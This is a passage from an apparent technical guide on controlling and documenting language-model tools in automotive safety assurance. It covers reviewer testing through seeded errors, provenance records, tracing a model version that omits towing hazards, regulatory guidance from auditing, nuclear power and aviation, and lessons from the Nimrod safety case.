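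The record system should make engineers lock their own list before they can see the AI's draft, because many people prefer to see the AI's answer first. An auditor can then compare when the engineer locked the list with when the draft first appeared. A reminder inside the tool is weaker. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* prompts the engineer after each section to check for anything missing and suggests areas where it may have overlooked hazards. This takes almost no effort, but the engineer has already read the draft by then, and the tool can suggest only areas it has identified.

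The team should base the time allowed for review on how long an unaided analysis takes, not on how quickly the model writes a draft. The 16 hours are an example and would need checking against past projects. Reviewers who start from a draft should not get less time, because the developers who started from an AI review took at least as long as those who worked from scratch. The safety manager should also check how long reviewers actually spend. A reviewer who accepts 200 claims in 50 minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each, including the time to open the source.

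The errors that the safety manager seeds should include omissions as well as false statements, because a reviewer can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. Some should come after a long run of correct items, when trust in the tool is highest, as in the radiology experiment. Reviewers should know that the team seeds errors, but not when. The manager also needs a list of every seeded error and must remove any that remain before the record system accepts the batch, because a seeded error left in the record could cause the top event.

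**Findings absent from the AI draft.** The team can count how many valid hazards on the final list were not in the model's draft:

share of new findings = valid hazards not in the draft / all valid hazards on the final list

Suppose this share falls from 25% (15 of 60) on one project to 4% (2 of 50) on the next. The model may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped checking, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which.

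To find out, the safety manager can remove 20 known hazards from a draft for an older project and recruit two groups of engineers who did not work on it. One group writes its own list of hazards, and the other reviews the shortened draft. If the first group finds 16 of the 20 and the second finds 6, reviewers have kept 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38%, of their ability to find missing hazards. Siddique had to assume this figure. One trial leaves a lot of uncertainty, because finding 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%, and known hazards may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of. Repeating the trial on several projects would still give the team better evidence about its own reviewers than any published figure.

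If the team also uses a second model, seeding errors is a way to measure what the model adds to the engineer's review. Suppose the manager seeds 20 errors in a safety case. The engineer finds 14 and the second model finds 15, but 13 of these are the same, so the model has found 2 that she missed. The team should also record the hours she spends on the model's false alarms. If she could have found more than 2 further errors in that time, the second model is making the review worse.

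## What records let a team find and correct an accepted error?

Reviewers miss some errors however well the team arranges their work, so the team also needs a way to find and correct false or incomplete claims it has already accepted, which is the right side of the bow-tie. Someone has to notice the error, often long after the engineers who accepted the claim have moved to another project. The team then has to find everything that depends on the claim, which is slow and uncertain unless the team recorded how each item got into the assurance record.

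### Recovery controls that find errors

An independent assessor examines the assurance record before approval. ISO 26262 requires more independence for more dangerous functions. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The assessor could still ask the language model used for the draft what the hazard list is missing, and the assessment may then miss the same hazards as the draft.

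Regulators are trying out these models too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power or renew its licence in slides on its own use of AI. In January 2026 it listed its staff's trials of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini as pre-deployment. The US Department of Energy plans an AI agent that would check AI-generated documents against NRC guidance before submission. If the applicant, the checking agent and the regulator all relied on similar models, the same omission could get past all three. This is a possible weakness, not a reported failure. The braking team can guard against it by asking its assessor to declare any AI tools used and to write a hazard list before consulting them.

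A later analysis by a different method can also expose a gap. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes how a nuclear licensee justifies a computer-based system partly by showing excellence at every stage of its production, and partly by independent confidence-building measures, which assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. For the braking team, a similar independent check could be a fault tree drawn by engineers who have not seen the hazard list. They would start from "the car loses stability during automatic braking" and work backwards to possible causes, such as ice, worn tyres or a trailer.

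Tests on the real car are valuable because the car's behaviour does not depend on anything the model wrote. A trailer will push the car sideways even if the hazard list omits it. But tests will show this only if someone attaches a trailer, so test drivers should choose their extra tests from material prepared without the AI tool, such as the sales brochure, which offers a tow bar as an option.

Field monitoring is the last chance to find the error. Suppose 100,000 of the cars each cover 12,000 km a year, and the system brakes hard for no reason once every 500,000 km, or 2,400 times a year across the fleet. If 2,000 owners each tow a trailer for 1,000 km a year, only about four of those events will involve a trailer, and an analyst who watches only the total will not notice them. The cars therefore need to report whether a trailer was connected, and the manufacturer needs to decide in advance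 how many reports of braking with a trailer will start an investigation. One might be a sensible threshold, because each report could involve an injury.

### Recovery controls that correct errors

Once the team suspects a fault in the tool, it should suspend the tool before looking for the cause, so that no more errors of the same kind enter the record. A suspension can cover one model version or one task. The tool administrator needs the authority to order a suspension alone, and the team should state in advance which test the tool must pass before anyone uses it again. Otherwise, project staff waiting for a hazard list will press for an early restart.

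The team also needs to trace errors in claims it has already accepted, because suspension does not correct them. Engineers trace forwards from a faulty hazard list to the requirements, tests and safety claims that depend on it. They also trace backwards to the model version, prompt or input that caused the fault, because it may have affected other items.

Rework means repeating the engineering that the error affected. The engineers have to add "hard braking while towing" to the list, rate the new hazard, derive requirements, change the design if necessary, and test it. If they only add the hazard to the list, the car will still have no requirement for towing and no trailer test. Until they finish, the safety case should mark the affected claims as withdrawn. They should work without the suspended tool and put the result through the same checks as any new item, because people in a hurry to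 close a problem can easily introduce another.

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a log of what each item in the assurance record is based on. Engineers can use each field in the table below to answer a question they are likely to ask during a recovery.

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task and time | Project, item number, approved task, user, date | Which items involved the tool? |
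| Model and version | Supplier's exact version identifier; date of the last test it passed | Which items came from the faulty version? |
| Settings | Randomness setting, seed, length limit, any search function | Could a setting have caused the fault? |
| Prompt | Full text, including standing instructions, and its hash | Did the wording change? |
| Inputs | Copy, revision and hash of each file; passages the tool retrieved | Did the tool have the right material? |
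| Output | Complete, unedited text of every run, including discarded ones | Did the model omit the hazard, or did a person delete it? |
| Reviewer's changes | Each addition, edit and deletion, with name and time | What did people repair or remove? |
| Reason for acceptance | What the reviewer compared the output with, and the result | Could this check have caught the error? |
| Dependent claims | Links to requirements, ratings, tests, safety claims and copies in other projects | What else has to change? |

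A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. An engineer can use the hash to confirm that a file is the one the model received, but nobody can rebuild the file from its hash, so the team has to keep the file too.

The reason for acceptance is the field people are most likely to fill in badly. An entry such as "Reviewed, no issues" gives an engineer nothing to recheck later. If the entry instead reads "Compared with revision 12 of the driving-situation catalogue, no gaps found", the engineer can open revision 12 and discover that it has no entry for towing. The check was therefore bound to miss the trailer case, and the team has to recheck every other list that passed it.

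Some tools search a set of documents and write their answer from the passages they find. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* demonstrates five ways such a tool can fail: it can retrieve the wrong passage, misinterpret the right one, rely on knowledge from outside the passages, invent something, or refuse to answer. All of these except refusal can produce a fluent wrong answer. The team needs a better index to fix a bad search, but a different prompt or model to fix a misreading. Without a record of the retrieved passages, it cannot tell which failure occurred.

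Links to the source data also help when the data changes. The National Reactor Innovation Center connected its drafting tool to a single authoritative store of engineering data, and expert reviewers judged the resulting safety chapter an acceptable first draft. If each statement links to the data item it uses, engineers who correct a pump's flow rate should be able to find every sentence that used the old figure.

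### A run manifest and call log in practice

The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, whose experiments the section on FMEA and STPA covers, already keeps about half of this record. For every analysis, it writes a run manifest, a file that lists the model, the randomness setting, the seed, the full command that started the run, and the versions of the tool and its supporting software. The manifest also includes hashes of the system description and the principles the model had to follow, so a later reader can detect a change to either.

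A separate call log has one line for each request the tool sends to a model. Each line records the time, the analysis step, the model and its settings, the hashes and lengths of the prompt and response, the response time and any error message.

By default, the tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses, to limit how much sensitive text it keeps. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's own principle that a log entry must be sufficient to reconstruct what was asked and answered. The tool saves the finished analysis, but an engineer who wants to know whether the prompt mentioned trailers will find only a hash. The braking team should turn on the option to store the full text and restrict who can read it.

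The listed fields also cover nothing after the model's output. Engineers can revise the analysis after each step, but no field records a reviewer's edits, the reason for accepting an item or the claims that depend on it. The tool links each hazard to the unsafe control actions and constraints that follow from it, but a team would have to link these to its own requirements and safety case.

#### Why a rerun may differ

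*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool whose old runs may be impossible to repeat exactly, which would prevent an engineer from rerunning one to see where it went wrong. The tool sends the seed and settings to the supplier, but some suppliers ignore the seed, and the service that passes on the requests can switch to different computers or model versions without notice.

The differences between runs can be small or large. One test system was automatic emergency braking. In three runs with different seeds, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 112 unsafe control actions each time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152 with a standard deviation of 4. When the tool analysed itself, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of about 17. A team that uses a hosted language model should not count on getting the same output from the same input. Adelard's report states that AI components will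 consistently behave this way, like any other software, and that may be true of a fixed model run on a company's own computers with the randomness switched off.

The paper is only partly right that the manifest makes a change in the model detectable, even though it cannot prevent one. If a rerun gives a response with a different hash, the supplier may have changed the model, or the same model may have produced different wording. The team can tell which happened only by comparing many runs from before and after the suspected change.

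#### The export gate

Eight automatic checks examine each finished analysis for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If they find any errors, an export gate stops the tool from producing a PDF or sending an email. An engineer can override the gate by writing a justification, which the tool copies word for word into the manifest. An assessor can later list every override and read the reasons.

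The gate has two gaps that matter to the braking team. First, the tool saves every analysis as ordinary text files, even one that fails the checks, so that engineers can repair it. An engineer can then copy a failed analysis into the hazard log. The braking team should therefore put its gate at the entrance to the assurance record, where its release gate already is. Second, an engineer can justify an override with any text, including "deadline". Requiring a second person to approve each override would make that excuse harder to use.

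The logs can also reveal failures that look like judgements in the final table. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, eight responses were cut off or otherwise unreadable, and the tool entered "not applicable" for the corresponding possible unsafe control actions. It logged the reason, which is much better than silently dropping them, but a reader who sees only the table could conclude that the model had considered these cases and found no danger. The team should therefore search the log for such entries before accepting the analysis.

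### Tracing the missing trailer hazards

Suppose the braking team's company uses the same AI tool on several projects and has accepted 60 hazard lists since introducing it. Every three months, the tool administrator gives the model the description of an older car whose hazards are well known and asks for ten separate drafts of its hazard list. In February, version A of the model included towing hazards in nine of the ten drafts. The supplier released version B on 3 March, and in the test on 4 May, version B included them in only two. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

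The administrator suspends version B for hazard lists on every project. He also stops it from sorting logs until it again passes the test with known failures, because a fault in one task is a reason to check the other. The team then has to find the lists that version B has already affected.

A search for "trailer" among the accepted hazards would not find them, because an omitted hazard has no entry. The team has to identify the drafts that version B wrote, then look for what is absent:

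| Query | Fields used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard lists drafted by version B | Task; model and version | 14 drafts |
| Of these, drafts for cars that can tow but with no towing hazard | Inputs; output | 9 drafts |
| Of these, lists to which nobody added a towing hazard | Reviewer's changes | 3 lists, including the braking team's |
| Everything linked to the three lists | Dependent claims | 3 claims of completeness, 11 requirements, 3 test plans, 1 claim copied into the next car's safety case |

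Engineers had repaired six of the nine drafts before accepting them, so the preventive controls worked in most cases. The team withdraws the 18 dependent items and begins rework. It also searches for towing hazards that reviewers had deleted from drafts by any version of the model. The search finds one more incomplete list. Version A had drafted that list correctly, so an investigation of version B alone would have missed the error.

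The version field may not show every model change. If the supplier had changed the model without changing its name, the team would have to examine every draft made since the last successful test. That would be the 21 drafts made between the February and May tests, instead of 14. More frequent tests would leave fewer drafts to examine.

Suppose the company had kept only the 60 final hazard lists. A text search could still find the lists that do not mention towing, say 22 of them. Some would be for cars that cannot tow, and in others an engineer may have ruled out trailers for a good reason, but the lists would not include the reasons. The engineers would have to investigate all 22 and search by hand for requirements and safety cases based on them.

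A version that drops towing hazards may also drop others, which is a bigger problem. With the full record, the company can ask engineers to analyse the 14 affected systems again. This would take 224 hours, at the 16 hours per system that the braking team reserves for a second engineer's list. With only the final documents, nobody could tell which lists version B had drafted, and analysing all 60 systems again would take 960 hours. A manager might well decide against that and check only for missing towing hazards.

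### What should reopen the risk record

The team's risk record consists of its bow-tie, tool classification and supporting analyses. These describe a specific AI model doing a specific task with specific inputs, so they can go out of date if any of those change, even if nobody changes the car.

Auditors also have to decide when to re-examine a tool. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, treats certification in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as applying to a tool only in a specific use. It suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool after an update that materially alters its performance, before a materially different use, when they observe problems, when standards or policies change, and after a certain amount of time.

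The word "materially" is hard to apply because a team cannot know whether an update has altered performance until it has tested the new version. Adelard's stricter position on AI in nuclear plant is that any change to a model's training inputs is likely to require complete revalidation, and that changes elsewhere in the system or its environment can make the old test data unsuitable. A team that buys a hosted model does not see most of these changes. It could run a short test after every known change and at regular intervals, and reopen the full record if the results get worse.

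| Trigger | Example | What the team does before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Supplier releases version B | Repeats the known-case tests for every approved task |
| New task | Engineers want the model to reword safety claims | Classifies the new use and adds its causes and controls to the bow-tie |
| Incident or late discovery | Assessor finds a missing hazard in an accepted list | Suspends, traces and reworks; corrects the bow-tie if a control failed |
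| Changed prompt | Someone adds "keep the list short" | Treats the prompt as a new version and repeats the tests |
| Changed data source | Test track adopts a new log format | Checks that the tool reads the new data correctly |
| Time | Twelve months pass with no other trigger | Reviews the whole record |

A changed prompt is probably the easiest trigger to miss, because an engineer can edit a sentence in seconds and the result may look tidier. The record system can catch the change by comparing each prompt's hash with the approved prompt's hash. It should also treat a near miss as an incident. If only the second engineer noticed that a draft had no towing hazards, the tool may be unreliable even though the final list is sound.

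### What regulators and oversight bodies ask for

Most published material about AI tools in assurance is advice or research, and the binding duties are older and more general. The table gives examples of both.

| Field | Binding requirement | Advice or research |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing in Britain | Standards on quality management, ISQM (UK) 1, and audit documentation, ISA (UK) 230 | FRC guidance on AI tools |
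| Nuclear power in Britain | Site licence conditions on safety cases and records | Adelard's report |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Applicants' information must be complete and accurate in all material respects (10 CFR 50.9) | Demonstrations by the US Department of Energy and the National Reactor Innovation Center |
| Civil aviation in the United States | Applicants must show that they comply and certify that they have done so (14 CFR 21.20) | Advisory circular AC 20-115D, which accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance for software |

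These binding requirements apply regardless of who or what drafted the evidence. An applicant who submits a test result invented by a language model has submitted inaccurate information, just as if an engineer had invented it.

#### Auditing as a parallel

The most detailed advice on records comes from auditing. Like a safety assessor, an auditor signs an opinion based on a file of evidence, and someone else may have to judge years later whether it was good enough. In June, the FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits, together with a review of how the six largest firms certify new technology.

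The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. The central files cover what the tool does, when its use is appropriate, how the firm chose and tested it, how staff should guard against automation bias, and when the firm approved and retired each version. The audit file records the tool and model versions, any configuration changes, the data or prompts the team entered, and how the team used the output. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of this material it can keep centrally.

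The braking team could copy this arrangement. The company would keep one description of the log sorter and its test results, and each project would record only its own runs. The FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more. It says a team may need to record less about the tool if, for instance, the team checks every output against the cited source. That is reasonable for false statements but not for omissions, which a check of the outputs can miss.

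Some of the FRC's concessions would make it harder to find and correct an accepted error. The FRC lets a team leave the version number off the audit file if the software allows only the latest approved version to be used. The firm could then find the affected audits only by comparing their dates with the central version history, which works only if that history is accurate. The FRC also lets a team that has run a tool several times use its judgement and document only the final run. This would be a mistake for a hazard list, because an earlier draft might contain the trailer case that the final one lacks.

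The FRC expects the firm to know which versions of a tool an outside supplier supports and whether, how and when the supplier will update them. If a supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures that the tool remains suitable. The braking team's repeated tests on known cases would be one way to ensure this.

In one of the FRC's fictional examples, an audit team uses AI to find unusual accounting entries that might indicate fraud. The tool flags several because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description, but the values turn out to be correct. The auditors realise that the unflagged entries with that description may be the odd ones, so they check those too and find that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong. Similarly, if the log sorter marks a run as a failure and the engineers find nothing wrong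 with it, they should check similar runs that it marked as passed.

The 2026 guidance gives another example, a tool that selects contracts for closer examination. Auditors do not check every classification. The audit file lists the selected contracts and the signs of risk in each. For log sorting, the team would also need the model's reasons for not selecting the other runs, since the missed failures are among them.

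The FRC calls the 2025 document "not prescriptive" and says that firms have to meet only the requirements in the auditing and quality management standards. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* presents the 2026 guidance as codifying good practice, and states that the firm and the partner in charge of the audit remain fully responsible for its quality. The parallel with safety has limits, because an audit aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material errors, and other procedures may compensate for a weak one, whereas a single missed hazard can lead to a death.

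#### Nuclear power and aviation

Adelard's report is mostly about AI in the operation of nuclear plant. It mentions writing safety cases as a possible use of generative AI, and says that checking an AI's output before anyone uses it may be more feasible in design and maintenance than during operation. It recommends research topics but does not set requirements for AI-written safety cases. It also warns that organisations often add a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for problems that the person could not easily have detected. Reviewers have some protection against this if the recorded reason for acceptance names the check they actually made.

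British nuclear site licences require the operator to preserve its records for 30 years unless the regulator approves another period. Suppliers often retire a language model within a few years, so a record that makes sense only if someone can run the model again will be of little use for most of that time. This is one reason to store full prompts and outputs instead of hashes.

In the United States, published evaluations concern the quality of AI drafts more than the records behind them. Nuclear News reports that a reviewer compared the 208-page licensing chapter to a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that still needs work. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes licensing mistakes more likely and should have no part in the process. No specific NRC rule on applicants' AI tools has come to light, but applicants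 would still have to submit accurate information without one. An applicant should ask the NRC early whether it wants a declaration of AI use and access to the provenance record.

In aviation, DO-178C's tool qualification does not cover a tool that drafts hazard lists, but the applicant must still certify compliance. The person certifying therefore has good reason to ask for the provenance record before signing.

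## What can the documentation not show?

Suppose the braking team gives its assessor a tool classification, a bow-tie, an FMEA, an STPA and a full provenance record. From these, the assessor can tell which model version drafted each hazard, who accepted it and what that person compared it with, but not whether the hazard list is complete, how much thought went into it, or whether someone used a chatbot without telling anyone. Manual assurance often has the same gaps, as defenders of AI tools usually reply, but this answers some of the objections much better than others.

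### Whether the hazard list is complete

A team can record every search it made and still have missed a hazard, because nobody knows the full set in advance. According to Siddique, experts legitimately disagree about what a good analysis looks like. He writes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, dividing it up in different ways and stopping at different levels of detail. The right answer also depends on how and where the product is used. If a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia. Similarly, the braking team's list could be complete for drivers who never tow but dangerously incomplete for those who do.

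Siddique notes that a plausible hazard list with a hazard missing does not count as a malfunction under current tool rules. The rules therefore do little to expose such omissions, and a team could have an empty malfunction log for a tool that has left out a hazard on every project.

Regulators accept handwritten hazard lists, although no one has ever proved one complete. Nobody knows much about how well the manual methods work, either. *Safety Cases*, a paper about the evidence for safety cases, asks how, in what circumstances and to what extent they meet their intended needs, and which research methods could find out. These basic questions are still open, even though British nuclear operators already have to use safety cases. Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to move. He writes that engineers now have to justify using AI and may in future have to justify not using it.

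No hazard list can be proven complete, so AI-assisted lists shouldn't be held to that standard. But their gaps may still differ in size from those in lists written by people. Graydon and Lehman warn against assuming that automation is good just because humans make mistakes. Experienced engineers have seen how hazard lists written by people turned out, whereas AI-drafted lists are recent and the models behind them keep changing. According to Siddique, companies also rarely share incident data because of liability and intellectual property, so each learns mostly from its own accidents.

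The team can at least avoid claiming to have identified all foreseeable hazards, a claim nobody can support. It can instead report what it did: "We paired 12 malfunctions with 140 driving situations, two engineers searched separately, and these are the hazards we found." An assessor can check that statement and might also notice that none of the 140 situations involves a trailer.

### How much thought went into it

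Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical but deserve very different levels of trust. Engineers may have worked through every failure in one table and used AI only for the formatting, while for the other they accepted the failures a model generated without searching for any of their own.

Alexander argues that nobody can tell from a finished hazard list how much people learned, and he says the same of safety cases and accident investigations. The documents may be worth little by themselves. He gives the example of the probability at the top of a fault tree, a number whose validity is often deeply questionable. He advises great caution in using generative AI for this work but does not rule it out.

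An assessor can ask about the process instead. Siddique suggests asking how people and AI divided each activity, whether there is evidence that the AI performs well enough on comparable tasks, and where each safety claim came from. He argues that if a model supplied most of the failures in an FMEA and people edited only the wording, the model's ability limits the quality of the table, however good the engineers are. These are sensible questions, but the assessor needs trustworthy records to answer them.

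*AI as Consumer and Participant*, a position paper from April 2026, makes the best case that such records can exist. It concerns model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a system's parts and requirements in a linked computer model instead of separate documents. Its example comes from the specification of a widely used modelling language and happens to concern braking. A vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres, on a road in poor condition. *AI as Consumer and Participant* describes asking the language model Claude why anyone chose 10 metres. Claude replied that the engineering model gave no reason and that the requirement was physically impossible. The necessary deceleration is

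*a* = *v*² / 2*d* = 27.8² / (2 × 10) ≈ 38.6 m/s²

or about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than tyres can achieve on any surface.

Claude was right, but its reasoning came from its training and not from the engineers' records. A different tool might have reasoned differently, and the team would have had nothing to check either answer against. Somebody usually knows the reason for such a value when it goes into the model. The reason may be in review minutes or a colleague's notes, but nobody attaches it to the requirement. The paper proposes that every value carry its source and status, so a reader can tell a design target from a verified figure. A named person must also review and commit each AI-assisted entry before it becomes part of the official record.

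The alternative is to reconstruct the reasons later, when certification approaches, which the paper calls one of the most persistent weaknesses of safety-critical engineering. A record made at the time of the decision is better evidence because an engineer who writes down in March why she rejected a hazard cannot adapt her reason to an accident that happens in November. This argument is stronger now that anyone can use a language model to produce a fluent justification for an old decision in seconds.

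The reply is partly persuasive, although the paper does not test it. A name and a time prove that someone took responsibility on a certain day, but not that she thought about the decision, and she could have asked the model to write her reason as well. The assessor can learn more by choosing three rejected hazards and asking the engineer to explain, without notes, why they do not apply.

### Whether anyone understands the system

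Bloomfield distinguishes the struggle in writing a safety case that builds understanding, and so helps people produce a good one, from the struggle that only slows down the writing. The braking team learns from working out what a trailer does to a car under hard braking, but not from renumbering 200 claims after a change of template.

Bloomfield believes the purpose of a safety case is to show understanding, and he cites one of the fundamental principles of Britain's nuclear regulator in support. On this view, a company should automate only work that its engineers learn nothing from. If the safety case were just a document, the company should automate as much of the writing as it could. Bloomfield also recalls preferring the "worse" of the safety reports he was reading. A rough report from people who know their system well can be a better basis for a decision than a polished one from people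 who don't.

The two kinds of effort are hard to separate in advance. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to eureka moments, and that a claim that is hard to put into formal logic may need attention. Suppose an engineer tidies up the sentence "the car stops before the obstacle" and realises that nobody has specified the road surface. If a model had tidied it up instead, the sentence would read just as well, but the engineer might never have noticed the omission.

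Six of the 14 works that Graydon and Lehman reviewed gave cost as a reason for using language models on safety cases. But safety cases are expensive mainly because gathering data and thinking are difficult, and Graydon and Lehman argue that nobody can automate the thinking. They ask how much a company can save by automating some of the typing. They also worry that automation makes the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. One question they want researchers to answer is whether people will still notice evidence against a claim once a model writes the argument for it.

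Suppose a hazard analysis takes 70 hours of investigation and thinking and 30 hours of writing. A model that did all the writing instantly would save 30% of the time. To reach the 60% that some vendors promise, the company would have to cut another 30 hours from the investigation and thinking. A manager who saw only the finished document would not know that those hours had been cut.

There are two good replies. One is that AI can contribute to understanding. Bloomfield hypothesizes that people learn from searching for defeaters and that a model can join the search as a colleague. An engineer who had never considered trailers would learn something if a model mentioned them and she then worked through the physics. The other is that Graydon and Lehman support their claim about thinking with argument rather than measurement, and they themselves call for experiments.

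Both replies depend on what the team does with the time it saves. If engineers spend it investigating the car, they may well understand more than before. If the manager shortens the schedule, they will probably understand less. The loss may also grow over the years. Siddique describes operational experience and judgement as the product of long feedback between engineers' predictions and what happens. A company whose engineers only review drafts could lose the ability to write a hazard list unaided while its paperwork stayed the same.

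The assessor can test the engineers' understanding directly. She could tell them that the supplier has proposed brakes that respond a tenth of a second later and, before anyone opens the hazard list, ask which hazards need another look. At 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres in that time. Engineers who did the analysis themselves should soon mention pedestrians and short gaps between cars.

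### Whether the controls work: the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

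London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the inquiry also found that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, very few of whom knew the document existed. The customer accepted it during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

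The gaps in the Nimrod safety case were fairly easy to see. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, lists 40% of the hazards as "Open" and another 30% as "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among those that nobody had dealt with properly. People signed off a document that said the aircraft was safe, although much of the work behind it had not been done.

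Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety" and found it throughout military safety cases. Many were far too long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out why it might not be. Auditors looked at the process and not at the substance. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors tended to chase paper trails and did not check what was happening on the ground.

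The braking team's bow-tie could have the same problem. Every quarter, the safety manager inserts ten false claims into the safety case, and for two years the test engineer catches all ten each time. An auditor would find eight signed test reports and a control marked green. But suppose the manager always makes a claim false by changing a number, and the engineer has learned to look for numbers that seem wrong. She might miss every claim that is false because a condition such as "on a dry road" is missing. The auditor would discover this only by inserting errors of a kind the manager has never used.

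Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them, make them shorter and write them in-house with a major role for front-line staff. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also supported the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where they are not yet controlled well enough. According to the procurement body Defence Equipment & Support, the inquiry also led to the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

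This reply succeeds as a defence of documentation, because someone had recorded the unfinished hazards and a customer who read the record could have refused to sign. The accident also supports the broader point that people can produce a bad safety case without AI, but a single case can't show how common such failures are.

A team that wants a model to write most of its safety case has more reason for concern. The Nimrod safety case failed largely because the people who wrote it were not those who knew the aircraft, and an AI tool makes that separation much easier. A team can now produce hundreds of pages in a day, so the length of a safety case, once weak evidence of effort, is now hardly evidence at all. Such length also conflicts with two of Haddon-Cave's six principles, that a safety case should be succinct and "document-lite".

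### When the tool drafts the record of its own risks

A team that already drafts its hazard list with a language model will be tempted to have the model draft the bow-tie for its own errors too. That draft could share the model's blind spots. It might include invented references and outdated inputs, which people often write about, but leave out failed tests filed under "does not count". The engineers reviewing it would see a sensible list of causes and overlook the same gap. The Iowa State researchers had their hazard-analysis tool analyse itself, but the experiment offers little reassurance because the tool's instructions already contained most of the answers they were looking for.

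*AI as Consumer and Participant* is a mild example. It argues for strict control of AI contributions, and its author used Claude to challenge the argument and edit the text. The paper names the model versions, states that the positions are the author's own, and offers full transcripts of the questions about the braking requirement. A reader can take this into account but cannot know which objections Claude failed to raise.

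People have long documented their own risks too, as the Nimrod's manufacturers did, and the usual remedy is to have someone independent do it. That remedy works well here, and this is the easiest gap in the documentation to close. A bow-tie for an AI tool may have only a dozen or so causes, so engineers can write them in a morning, starting from errors the team has logged, before asking a model for additions. Somebody must then compare the result with evidence that no model wrote, such as raw test logs.

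### Use that nobody declares

A provenance record contains only the runs of the approved tool. If the second engineer is short of time and asks a chatbot on her phone for a hazard list, the record will show a list in her name and, correctly, that she had not seen the model's draft. But the two lists may come from similar models, and both may omit the trailer. Their close agreement will then look like a sign that little is missing.

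Software might be able to detect this. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained classifiers to tell human-written assurance cases from ones generated by GPT-4o, using both the text and the links between claims. The best classifiers were right about 97% of the time. But they judged only 72 cases, 61 of them AI-generated, so always answering "AI" would have scored 85%. The published scores correspond to two errors, including at least one human-written case classified as AI-generated.

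The classifiers may also have learned to recognise incidental features of the cases rather than signs of AI authorship. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole dataset, 39 came from a single drone dataset and had a different format from all the AI-generated ones. Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to supply the links in the AI-generated cases, and they acknowledge that the classifiers might be detecting traces of that prompt. The experiment does not cover the most likely form of undeclared use, in which an engineer edits a chatbot's draft until it sounds like her own writing.

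Even a fairly good detector would produce false accusations. Suppose a company checks 100 safety cases, 10 of which engineers secretly generated with AI, and the detector catches all 10. If it also flags one in 11 human-written cases, it will wrongly flag about 8 of the other 90, so nearly half of the 18 accusations will be false. Judging by style is no more reliable. Alexander used em dashes for years before generative AI was available, and he now hesitates to use them because some readers will take them as a sign of AI.

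Undeclared authorship is older than language models. Haddon-Cave reports that secretaries at consultancies wrote some of the military safety cases. But a chatbot is always available, costs almost nothing and leaves no invoice, so comparing AI use with manual work helps less here than anywhere else. The company can reduce the temptation by approving a useful tool, allowing enough time and not punishing people who admit to using an unapproved one. It can also ask the second engineer to sign a statement that she used no AI and, for the most dangerous functions, have her write her list in a room without internet access. None of these measures proves that nobody used a chatbot, so an assessor should treat the independence of two lists as an assumption unless someone supervised the work.

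### What the record can support

| Question | What the record shows | What it only suggests | What it cannot show | Extra evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard list complete? | The searches the team made and the hazards it found | That the team searched widely | That no hazard is missing | Separate analysis by another method; reports from cars on the road |
| How much thought went into it? | Who accepted each item, when, and for what stated reason | Care, if the reasons are specific and the pace is realistic | What the engineer really considered | Interview about rejected hazards, without notes |
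| Do the engineers understand the system? | Their names, roles and edits | Understanding, if they made important corrections | Whether they would see the effect of a change | Exercise with an unfamiliar design change, before they open the list |
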